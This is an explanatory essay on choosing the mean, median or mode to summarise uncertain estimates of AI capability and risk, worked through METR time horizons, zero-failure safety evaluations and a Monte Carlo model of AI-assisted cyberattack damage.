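# Mean, median or mode: how to summarise uncertainty in estimates of AI capability and risk

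## Posterior distributions and the numbers that summarise them

Estimates of what an AI system can do, or of how much harm AI might cause, are uncertain. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a probability distribution, which gives a weight to each value the quantity might have. Readers usually see only one number taken from the distribution, perhaps with a range. The common choices for that number are the mean, the median and the mode, which can differ by a factor of two or more on the same evidence.

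METR, a Berkeley research group that evaluates AI models, publishes a figure of this sort. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate is 3 hours above the bottom of that range and more than 15 hours below the top. One of the measure's main authors said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was even less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a headline figure of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Anyone who repeats the 12-hour figure is using a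 summary of that spread, probably without knowing which summary it is.

### From evidence to a posterior

Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for turning evidence into a distribution. It starts from a *prior*, which records how plausible each value was before the evidence came in. The *likelihood* is the probability of seeing that evidence if a given value were the true one. Multiply prior by likelihood, value by value, rescale so that the total is 1, and the result is the *posterior*: the probability distribution over the unknown quantity once the evidence is in. In the notation of Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, with θ for the unknown and y for the data:

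p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

The upright bar means "given". The term p(y) is the probability of the data averaged over every value of θ that the prior allows, and dividing by it rescales the product of the prior and the likelihood.

The following example is invented and small enough to work by hand. Suppose that a new model's time horizon must be 1, 4, 6, 16 or 36 hours, and that experience with earlier models suggests the prior in the table below. The model attempts one task that takes a skilled person 4 hours, and passes. METR assumes that a model's success rate falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. In the simplest version, with a slope of 1, a model with horizon h passes a task of length t with probability h / (h + t). A model with a 1-hour horizon would therefore pass this task one time in five, and a model with a 36-hour horizon would pass it nine times in ten.

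| Horizon (hours) | Prior | Likelihood of the pass | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.050 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 35% | 0.5 | 0.175 | 35% | 45% |
| 6 | 25% | 0.6 | 0.150 | 30% | 75% |
| 16 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.080 | 16% | 91% |
| 36 | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 | 9% | 100% |

The fourth column adds up to 0.5, which is p(y), and dividing each entry by 0.5 gives the posterior.

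The *posterior mode* is the value at which the posterior is highest, here 4 hours. Statisticians also call it the MAP estimate, for "maximum a posteriori". The *posterior median* is the value with half of the probability on each side. Five values do not split evenly, so the convention is to take the first one at which the running total reaches 50%, and that is 6 hours. The *posterior mean*, or conditional mean, is the probability-weighted average:

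0.10 × 1 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.16 × 16 + 0.09 × 36 = 9.1 hours

So the same posterior gives 4, 6 or 9.1 hours, depending on which summary is used. The mean is not one of the values the horizon could have, and three quarters of the probability lies below it. The 36-hour case has only a 9% probability but contributes more than a third of the mean.

The pass also moved the three numbers by different amounts. The median rose from 4 hours to 6 and the mean from 6.55 to 9.1. The mode stayed at 4, so someone who tracked only the mode would have seen no effect from the test.

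A *quantile* is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The median is the 50% quantile, and the 90% quantile in the table is 16 hours. A *credible interval* is a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. Quite different ranges can hold nearly the same share. For example, 1 to 16 hours holds 91% of the posterior, and 4 to 36 hours holds 90%. The usual convention is to choose the range that leaves out equal probability at each end. Which single number to publish depends on how bad each kind of error is, which statisticians express as a *loss function*.

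METR estimates its headline horizon by maximum likelihood, which uses no prior. METR (2026) explained in March that its software looks for the horizon and slope that make the model's record of passes and failures most probable. If the prior is flat, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, so both peak in the same place. Of the three summaries, the headline horizon is therefore closest to a mode.

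A correction that METR made that month shows how a fit can include a prior without anyone noticing. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes. Algebraically, this penalty is the logarithm of a bell-shaped prior centred on a slope of zero. The older figures were therefore posterior modes, under a prior that METR now considers poorly motivated. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

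### Probabilities of events, and magnitudes

A time horizon is a magnitude, like a loss in dollars, a death toll or a date. Much of the argument about AI risk is instead about events, which Mana (2016), in *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics*, defines as things that either occur or do not occur. The unknown is then a probability, a number between 0 and 1. This difference matters for summaries because a magnitude may have no upper limit, so a small chance of a huge value can raise its mean considerably, while the mean of a probability can never exceed 1.

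Facts about the world fix the rate at which something happens, and a distribution over a probability expresses uncertainty about those facts. Some people find such a distribution confusing because they don't see how someone whose probability for an event is 50% could be uncertain about the 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on around a third, fails every time on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. Suppose for simplicity that it passes the mixed ones half of the time. Its chance of passing a task picked at random from this group is then 50%, the same as the chance of a fair coin landing heads. If it passes once and tries the same task again, its chance rises to five in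 six, about 83%, because the pass is evidence that this is one of the tasks it always solves. A fair coin that has landed heads still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. The 50% figure is the same for the coin and the randomly picked task, but the distributions behind it are different.

The probability that the event will happen next time, called the *predictive probability*, is the average over that distribution. For example, the invented model from the table has a 20%, 50%, 60%, 80% or 90% chance of passing another 4-hour task, depending on its true horizon. Weighted by the posterior, those chances average 58%. Putting the mean horizon of 9.1 hours into the curve wrongly gives 69%, because the average of a curve's outputs is generally not its output at the average input. The median horizon of 6 hours, however, gives 60%, which is also the median of the five chances.

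Sosa and colleagues work through the textbook case of a rate from 0 to 1. The prior is a Beta distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of curves on that range with two parameters, a and b. After y successes in n attempts, the posterior is also a Beta distribution, with mean (a + y) / (a + b + n). If an AI agent fails in all eight attempts to break into a test network, and the prior was flat (a = b = 1), the posterior mean is 10%, the median is about 7% and the mode is zero. An evaluator who published the mode would therefore be giving a break-in zero probability after just eight failed attempts.

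A fair objection is that the 10% comes entirely from the prior. Sosa and colleagues show that this posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, which is zero here. A prior mean of 1% (a = 1, b = 99) would give a posterior mean of about 0.9%. Eight attempts are too few to settle a disagreement between these priors, and a published figure of 10% or 0.9% is hard to interpret without the prior behind it.

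### When the summaries agree

If a posterior is symmetrical, has a single peak and has a finite mean, then its mean, median and mode are the same number, so it doesn't matter which one a report uses. The condition on the mean rules out cases like the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetrical and has a single peak, but has tails so thick that its mean does not exist. The most familiar distribution that meets all three conditions is the bell-shaped normal distribution. Under fairly mild conditions, a posterior gets closer and closer to a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood value as data accumulate, and the influence of the prior fades.

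Putting an upper limit on a model's horizon requires tasks that it fails, and data on such tasks is limited for the strongest AI models. METR's suite holds about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and Lee points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The mean, median and mode can differ for two reasons. First, the distribution may have a long tail on one side, which pulls the mean away from the mode. A common model for this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Second, the distribution may have several peaks, as when experts fall into camps, and the mean can then lie between the peaks at a value that hardly anyone believes.

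A lopsided interval is often a sign of a long tail. METR's error bars on time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5 they were a factor of 2.7 down and 4.2 up, so the upper side is longer even when measured as a ratio.

A milder case comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval extends 0.4 below the estimate and 0.9 above it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall best guess was a doubling of the pace, with the true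 figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. This range is wider than the benchmark interval, as expected for a judgement that also draws on interviews and internal records. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public version had, in METR's words, "multiple plausible interpretations".

### Bootstrap intervals

Many published ranges, including METR's for time horizons, are bootstrap intervals rather than credible intervals. Analysts make bootstrap intervals by resampling the data. METR's program draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It fits the success curve to the resampled data, records the horizon, and repeats the process. The interval is the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

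A bootstrap interval measures how much the estimate would vary if the data had come out differently, whereas a credible interval is a range that probably contains the unknown quantity, given a prior and the observed data.

With plenty of data, confidence intervals and credible intervals are nearly the same, so the distinction rarely matters. With a small task suite it can matter a good deal, because resampling tasks captures the chance variation in which tasks are included but misses errors that every resample shares. The bootstrap covers the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. It misses uncertainty about the shape of the success curve, and reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. It also misses errors in the human completion times. METR roughly estimates that correcting these would lower the strongest models' horizons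 by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

Most of these adjustments lower the estimate. The adjusted figures generally stay inside METR's published intervals, which are very wide, so the adjustments cast less doubt on those intervals than on the headline figures. But a posterior that gave some weight to each alternative would probably have a mean, median and mode somewhat below the 11 hours 59 minutes that METR published for Claude Opus 4.6. As of March 2026, METR had not fitted a fully Bayesian model that could show how far below.

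## Which summary is best for which decision

Anyone who acts on a single estimate will usually be off by some amount, and a loss function specifies how bad each error is. Let L(a, θ) be the loss from using the estimate a when the true value is θ. Since θ is unknown, we compare estimates by their expected loss, which is L(a, θ) averaged over the posterior. The mean, the median and the mode each minimise expected loss under a different loss function.

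The invented posterior for a model's time horizon is a small example of this. It assigns a probability of 10% to 1 hour, 35% to 4 hours, 30% to 6 hours, 16% to 16 hours and 9% to 36 hours.

| Number used | Average squared error | Average absolute error (hours) | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (mode) | 117.3 | 5.70 | 65% |
| 6 hours (median) | 100.9 | 5.50 | 70% |
| 9.1 hours (mean) | 91.3 | 7.05 | 100% |

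The mean does best on squared error, the median on absolute error and the mode on the chance of being exactly right.

### Squared error and absolute error

To see why squared error always favours the mean, write m for the posterior mean and split the error into two parts: a − θ = (a − m) + (m − θ). Squaring this and averaging over the posterior produces a cross term, 2(a − m) times the average of (m − θ). That average is zero, because m is the average of θ. What remains is

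average of (a − θ)² = (a − m)² + variance of θ

The variance doesn't depend on a, so the best choice is a = m. *An introduction to computational complexity in Markov Chain Monte Carlo methods* (Alonzo Matamoros, 2020) proves this in a few lines. The proof requires a finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack (a few have no finite mean either). In the table, the variance is 91.3, and using 4 hours instead of the mean adds (4 − 9.1)² = 26.0 to the expected squared error.

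The median minimises the expected absolute error. If the estimate is 4 hours, raising it by one minute has a 55% chance of reducing the error by a minute, because there is a 55% chance that the horizon is longer than 4 hours, and a 45% chance of increasing the error by a minute. Raising the estimate therefore reduces the expected error, and continues to do so up to 6 hours. Only 25% of the probability lies above 6 hours, so raising the estimate further would increase the expected error. The best estimate is always the median, which has no more than half of the probability on either side.

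Squaring makes a 20-hour error count 400 times as much as a 1-hour error, so the mean responds strongly to remote possibilities. If the longest horizon in the example were 360 hours instead of 36, the mean would rise from 9.1 to 38.3 hours, but the median would still be 6.

### Unequal costs

Squared and absolute error both treat an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad. For AI capabilities, that is often wrong. A security team that prepares for a 6-hour model and faces a 16-hour one is probably in more trouble than a team that over-prepared by 10 hours.

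Suppose each hour of underestimate does nine times as much harm as an hour of overestimate. Raising the estimate slightly then prevents nine units of harm if the truth is higher and adds one unit if it is lower. These effects balance when the truth is nine times as likely to be below the estimate as above it, which is at the 90% quantile. In general, if underestimates do u harm per unit and overestimates do o, the best estimate is the quantile at u / (u + o). If the two harms are equal, this is the 50% quantile, or median.

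The 90% quantile of the invented posterior is 16 hours. If underestimates are weighted nine times as heavily as overestimates, its expected loss is 24.9 units, compared with 39.9 for the median and 35.3 for the mean. The mean is higher than the median here, but that doesn't make it a suitable safety margin against underestimation.

Sosa and colleagues derive the standard equal-tailed credible interval from a pair of lopsided loss functions of this kind. The top of a 95% interval is the best single number if underestimating is 39 times as bad as overestimating by the same amount, and the bottom is best if the reverse is true. They also concede that experts can rarely state a loss function, so most analysts use the standard ones. It is much easier to ask experts roughly how many times worse one error is than the other, and the answer is enough to pick a quantile.

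### The usual case for the mode, and a counterexample

Under the rule in the table's last column, a miss by 1 hour is as bad as a miss by 30. With five separate values, the best estimate under that rule is the most probable one. A continuous quantity needs a tolerance, because the chance of hitting its true value exactly is zero. Let the loss be 0 if the estimate a is within δ of the true value θ, and 1 otherwise. The best a is then the centre of the window of width 2δ that holds the most posterior probability. For small δ, a window holds roughly 2δ times the density at its centre, so as δ shrinks, the best window should settle on the highest point of the density. Sosa and colleagues present this argument without conditions, as does Alonzo Matamoros.

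Bassett and Deride (2018) showed in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* that it fails in general. Their counterexample is a continuous density with its highest peak at zero, where it equals 1. The peak is so steep that even a narrow window around zero includes values well below 1. Next to each whole number n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is a plateau of height 1 − 1/2ⁿ and width about 1/2ⁿ. The plateaus get narrower and taller further out, but none is as tall as the peak at zero.

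With a tolerance of 0.001, a window on the plateau at 8 holds 0.199% of the probability, slightly more than the 0.194% in a window on the spike. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the best window is on the plateau at 12. The best estimate moves further outwards as the tolerance shrinks, while the mode stays at zero.

Bassett and Deride also proved a condition under which the usual argument works. For some height, the region where the density exceeds that height must be bounded and have a non-empty interior (on a line, it must contain at least a short interval). No height qualifies in the counterexample, because the plateaus' heights get closer to 1 the further out they are. Any density with a single peak meets the condition. So does practically any posterior for a probability, since a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

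Real posteriors will therefore nearly always pass, so the counterexample matters mainly as a correction to the textbooks. The mode's more serious weakness is its all-or-nothing loss function, which treats all errors as equally bad. That suits a choice among separate hypotheses, such as which of three people wrote a message, because there are no near misses. But most people who plan around a time horizon or a death toll care how far off the estimate is.

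### Hours or log-hours

The mode also depends on the scale. Suppose a posterior puts 30% on horizons from 2 to 4 hours, 40% on 4 to 8 hours and 30% on 8 to 16 hours. Dividing each probability by the width of its range gives average densities of 15%, 10% and 3.75% per hour, so the density is highest between 2 and 4 hours. But horizons are often easier to compare on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same width. Each range is one doubling, so the densities per doubling are 30%, 40% and 30%, and the highest is now between 4 and 8 hours, although the probabilities haven't changed. The density of the natural logarithm of h is the density of h multiplied by h, which gives more weight to larger values.

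*Bayesian Learning with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Fontbona and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme case of how the mode depends on the choice of variable. If a probability p has a flat distribution from 0 to 1, every value is equally a mode. But the density of √p is highest at 1, and the density of 1 − √(1 − p) is highest at 0. By choosing the variable, someone could get a mode of either "certain" or "impossible" from the same beliefs.

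The median doesn't have this problem. Half of the probability lies below the same horizon whether the axis shows hours, minutes or log-hours, and the same goes for every other quantile.

The mean does change when it is calculated in logarithms instead of hours, because the average of the logarithms differs from the logarithm of the average. For the invented posterior, averaging the logarithms and converting back to hours gives 6.0 hours, against a mean of 9.1. The 9.1 minimises squared error in hours and the 6.0 minimises squared error in doublings, so the choice depends on whether going from 4 hours to 8 matters as much as going from 16 to 32.

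METR's maximum-likelihood estimate of the time horizon is also the same whether the horizon is measured in hours or log-hours, because a likelihood is not a probability density over the horizon. The estimate equals the posterior mode only on a scale where the prior is flat, and a prior that is flat in hours is not flat in log-hours.

Sosa and colleagues note a related problem for models with several unknowns, such as a horizon and a slope. Suppose a short horizon with a steep slope has a 40% probability, a long horizon with a steep slope has 30%, and a long horizon with a shallow slope has 30%. The most probable pair has a short horizon, yet there is a 60% probability that the horizon is long. The mean horizon is the same whether or not the analyst tracks the slope.

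### One future event

The argument for the mean is stronger when estimating the probability of a single event, because it doesn't depend on choosing squared error or any other loss function. If a system has an unknown failure rate p, the predictive probability that it fails on its next use equals the posterior mean of p.

Suppose an operator knows that system A fails in exactly 1% of uses, while system B has a 90% chance of never failing and a 10% chance of failing in 10% of uses. The mean failure rate is 1% for both, so each has a 1% chance of failing on its next use. If a failure costs $10,000, the expected cost per use is $100, and a human check that prevents the failure is worth buying for less than $100. The median and mode of B's failure rate are both zero, so an operator who used either would conclude that B needs no check at any price. Common scoring rules for published forecasts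 also reward the mean, because it is the forecaster's actual chance of seeing the event.

The mean is also enough for calculating the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates this number by multiplying an estimated failure probability by the number of queries. Because the calculation is linear, only the posterior mean affects the result. Over 1,000 uses, A and B both have 10 expected failures.

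### No failures in 100 runs

Evaluators of AI systems often have to estimate a failure rate without having seen any failures. Suppose a system has completed 100 independent test runs without a failure, and the prior on its failure rate p is flat from 0 to 1. The posterior density is 101(1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is highest at p = 0 and falls as p increases. The share of the posterior below any rate x is 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰¹, so the quantiles are easy to calculate.

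| Summary of the failure rate | Value |
|---|---|
| Mode | 0 |
| Median | 0.68% |
| Mean | 0.98% |
| 95% upper bound | 2.9% |

The mean is 1/102, or about one failure in a hundred uses. The upper bound is close to the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of clean runs. A system that fails in 1% of uses has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, so a clean record is quite compatible with that rate.

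*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes an AI system that turns written requirements into formal engineering models. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases, and the paper reports 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for cases drawn from the same mixture. With a flat prior, the mean failure rate would be about 0.17%. The mode would be zero, as it would be after any number of tests without a failure.

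### A thousand later uses

The mean is the right summary for estimating the chance that the next use fails or the expected number of failures. People also often want to know the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 uses, and the mean gives the wrong answer to that.

If the failure rate p is known, the chance of no failure in 1,000 uses is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If it is unknown, the predictive chance is that expression averaged over the posterior for p. With a flat prior and n clean runs so far, the chance that the next k runs are also clean is (n + 1) / (n + k + 1). For n = 100 and k = 1,000, this is 101/1,101, or about 9%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 91%.

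Plugging a single rate into the formula gives something else:

| Rate used | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|
| Mode, 0 | 0 |
| Median, 0.68% | 99.9% |
| Mean, 0.98% | 99.99% |
| Whole posterior | 91% |

The chances of a run with no failures differ by a factor of more than 1,000, even though 91% and 99.99% look close. Using the mean of p always overstates the chance of at least one failure, because (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, the chance of no failures, curves upwards, so its average over the possible values of p is higher than its value at the mean.

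The expected number of failures doesn't show how likely a system is to fail at least once. Systems A and B both have about 10 expected failures in 1,000 uses, but A, with its known 1% rate, is almost certain to fail at least once, while B has only a 10% chance of doing so. If B fails at all, it will fail about 100 times. Uncertainty about the rate concentrates the failures in the cases where the rate is high and leaves other cases with none.

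The safe procedure is to compute the quantity that the decision depends on for every possible rate, then average the results. In an example from *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), that quantity is the model's lowest safety rate on any prompt. The paper's posterior for JailbreakBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, gives a 90% probability that there is at least one harmful prompt on which the model behaves safely less than 2% of the time. An attacker can reuse that prompt, so the average safety rate across prompts is irrelevant to this threat.

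The risk from repeated use also depends on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task and has failed all ten attempts at each. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent's chances are no better in deployment than in the test, which the test itself can't check.

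### How much depends on the prior

All the figures for the 100 clean runs assume the flat prior. The next table uses the same record with different priors.

| Prior on the failure rate | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound | At least one failure in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 0.98% | 2.9% | 91% |
| Beta(½, ½), with more weight near 0 and 1 | 0.50% | 1.9% | 70% |
| Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1% | 0.50% | 1.5% | 83% |
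| Beta(1, 999), with a mean of 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.27% | 48% |
| 50% "cannot fail", 50% flat | 0.01% | 0 | 0.9% |

The chance of at least one failure ranges from under 1% to 91% on the same evidence, depending on the prior. The two priors with a posterior mean of 0.50% give different chances, 70% and 83%, which also suggests that the mean alone isn't enough to determine the chance of failure.

The prior has this much influence because a run of harmless responses provides little evidence for distinguishing one small harm rate from another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result changes the odds between two hypotheses. After 520 harmless responses, the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall only to 0.77 of what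 they were. After 100 harmless responses, the odds for the lower pair fall only to 0.95 of what they were, so an evaluator's opinion about rates that low barely changes. Kaur calculates that for any harm rate below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 harmless responses could not halve the odds that a model has that rate rather than half of it.

Neither end of the table is very believable. The flat prior implies that, before anyone tested it, the developer's system had a 99% chance of failing in more than 1% of uses, which is too pessimistic for most systems that reach this stage. The half-and-half prior allows for the possibility that the system can't fail at all, which is reasonable for a program with a proof of correctness but not for a language model, which picks its words partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026)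 found non-zero failure rates in every model it tested, and no randomness setting eliminated failures. Its estimates started near zero with few samples per prompt and stabilised only after a moderate number.

The best available prior probably comes from the measured failure rates of similar systems. If there are none, the best answer to the 1,000-use question is a range of estimates from several priors. The flat prior is a reasonable choice for the cautious end of that range.

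### Error bars on small evaluations

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines how evaluators usually express this uncertainty. The central limit theorem (CLT) states that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. It leads to the usual error bar for a success rate r measured on N questions, which is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/N).

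When a system passes every run, r(1 − r) is zero, so the error bar has no width and the system appears certain to pass every time. With one, two or three failures in 100 runs, the bar extends above 100%. Bootstrapping doesn't help when there are no failures, because resampling 100 passes always gives 100 passes.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and counted how often each method's interval contained the true success rate. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval, a standard non-Bayesian formula, and credible intervals from a flat prior did well even on small tests. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model of the grouping gave the right coverage at every test size.

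The simulation may have favoured the Bayesian intervals, because it drew the true success rates from the same flat distribution that those intervals used as their prior. When Bowyer and colleagues reran it with models that were mostly good or mostly bad, the Bayesian intervals generally still contained the true rate at least as often as the standard ones. This is good evidence for using Bayesian intervals on ordinary benchmarks, where success rates vary widely.

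This evidence is weaker for rare failures, where the type of credible interval starts to matter. After 100 runs without a failure, the equal-tailed 95% interval runs from 0.025% to 3.6%. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of producing such a record, and the interval then misses the true rate of 0.01% because it excludes the lowest 2.5% of the probability. The highest-density interval, from 0 to 2.9%, and the Wilson interval, from 0 to 3.7%, both include the true rate.

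## Computing the mean by sampling: Monte Carlo risk models

The posterior mean is easy to calculate when the unknown can take only five values, as in the invented time-horizon example. But a risk model may have a dozen unknown inputs, each of which could take any value in a range. Even ten values for each of twelve inputs would give a trillion combinations. The Monte Carlo method avoids calculating them all by averaging over a random sample.

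The computer draws one value for each input from that input's distribution, runs the model with those values and records the output. It repeats this N times, often tens of thousands, then averages the outputs to estimate the mean. Likely values come up more often than unlikely ones, so a plain average of the outputs is already weighted by probability.

A second set of draws would give a slightly different average. The typical size of this variation is the standard error, s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the outputs and N is the number of draws. The invented posterior has a variance of 91.3, so s is about 9.6 hours. With 100 draws, the standard error of the mean horizon is about 1 hour, and with 10,000 draws it is about 6 minutes. The formula requires a finite variance but doesn't include the number of inputs, so the method suits models with many inputs.

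The draws also give quantiles. If the computer sorts 100,000 outputs from lowest to highest, the 95,000th estimates the 95% quantile. Estimates far out in the tail are less reliable because they rest on few draws. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about ten times in 100,000 draws, with a standard deviation of about three.

The standard error measures only the random error from sampling. If the input distributions are bad guesses, more draws will make the estimated mean more precise but won't correct those guesses.

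### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used Monte Carlo to estimate how much AI adds to the annual cost of cyberattacks. The project, led by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, covers nine scenarios. They range from amateurs who divert invoice payments to state hackers who steal weapons designs. Each scenario has the same basic formula:

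annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step the attacker has to complete, such as gaining access to the network, running malicious code and spreading to other machines.

In the scenario that the paper documents most fully, a gang of about ten people attacks a small or medium-sized company with ransomware. The best guesses for a world without AI are 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang each year, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying them gives $102 million of damage a year. Murray and colleagues note that they calculated this figure without fitting distributions or running a simulation.

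The paper estimates the effect of AI by linking the inputs to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts estimated each input assuming attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. The paper compares the best AI of October 2025 with a hypothetical system that solves even the hardest tasks on both benchmarks.

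Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, gave estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten inputs at each of five difficulty levels, and then revise them after a group discussion. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues relied on simulated experts, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering as five different cybersecurity specialists. The simulated experts also gave estimates for the small-company scenario, which allows a comparison with the human experts.

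### Turning best guesses into distributions

For each input, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. Murray and colleagues cite research showing that people asked for a central value tend to report their mode. They consider combining these modes directly across experts and inputs "statistically unsound", because the result does not meaningfully summarise the total risk.

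In their own results for small-company ransomware with October 2025 AI, for example, the modes for the nine uncertain technical steps multiply to 11%, but the mode for the chance of a successful attack is 1.6%. Even if success also requires the victim to pay, which has a mode of 34%, the product is 3.7%, still more than double the 1.6% mode.

Murray and colleagues therefore use each best guess as one ingredient of a distribution. For probabilities, they fit Beta distributions. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they fit PERT distributions, which are Beta distributions stretched to cover a range from a to b. A PERT distribution has a single peak at the mode m, and its mean is

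(a + 4m + b) / 6

The baseline estimate for the number of gangs is 10, with a range of 1 to 40. If 1 and 40 were absolute limits, the mean would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5 gangs.

But the paper gives 1 and 40 as the 5% and 95% quantiles, so a tenth of the probability should lie outside them, and the fitting program has to find a and b. If a is practically zero, b must be about 69 to leave 5% of the probability above 40, and the mean is (0 + 40 + 69) / 6, or about 18. The fit is imperfect because this curve's 5% quantile is near 3 instead of 1, and no PERT distribution matches all three numbers.

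So the same three numbers give a mean of 13.5 or 18, depending on what the bounds represent. If the inputs are independent, using 18 gangs instead of 10 raises the mean annual damage from $102 million to about $185 million, without similar adjustments to the other inputs. If an expert with a lopsided range gave their median as the best guess, treating it as the mode would probably make the fitted mean too high.

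### Sampling one expert at a time

In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws every input from that expert's distributions. This preserves any tendency of an expert to give high or low estimates across all inputs.

For example, suppose one expert expects 10 successful attacks that cost $1 million each, and another expects 100 that cost $10 million each. Their totals are $10 million and $1 billion, with a mean of $505 million. If the computer picked an expert separately for each input, half of the runs would combine one expert's number of attacks with the other's cost, and the mean would fall to about $303 million. Neither expert believes in those combinations. Picking one expert for each run and using all of that expert's estimates avoids them. This is equivalent to averaging the experts' distributions of total damage with equal weights, which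 is one of several ways to pool opinions.

The draws describe uncertainty about average damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that all the randomness comes from uncertainty about the inputs, and none from the luck that makes one year worse than another. For example, the model uses a baseline ransom payment of $165,000 per technically successful attack, because about 30% of victims pay and their average payment is $550,000. Every such attack in the model costs this average amount, even though most victims pay nothing.

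This simplification doesn't bias the mean, but it can make the quantiles misleading. Suppose experts were certain that an attack causing $1 billion of damage had a 1% chance of happening each year. Every draw, and therefore the 95% quantile, would be $10 million, although the actual damage in any year would be either zero or $1 billion.

A model like this can therefore support a claim such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion". It can't give the probability that next year's damage will exceed $1 billion, although the methodology paper's abstract describes the method as enabling such claims. Estimating that probability would take a second layer of draws to simulate what happens in a particular year, which Murray and colleagues list as a possible extension.

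### Human and simulated experts

The cyber paper's main charts show the mean damage with AI divided by the mean damage without it. The error bars show the interquartile range, the middle half of the draws.

For small-company ransomware, the human experts expected AI to increase damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The mean of the human distribution was above the interquartile range, so more than three quarters of the draws were below the mean. A long upper tail can raise the mean this far, which makes it a poor guide to a typical draw.

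Murray and colleagues also compared the tails after subtracting each distribution's median and dividing by its interquartile range to remove differences in scale. The human experts' tails became heavier as the AI became more capable, which is reasonable because nobody had observed the effects of an AI system that could solve all the tasks. The simulated experts' tails showed no such pattern, and their draws stayed closer to the median. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did, perhaps because the five personas were too similar.

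The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. If the humans are closer to the truth, the simulated experts' estimates for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. Nine volunteers estimating one scenario is too little evidence to show that the humans are closer, and the paper has no real-world outcomes to check either group against.

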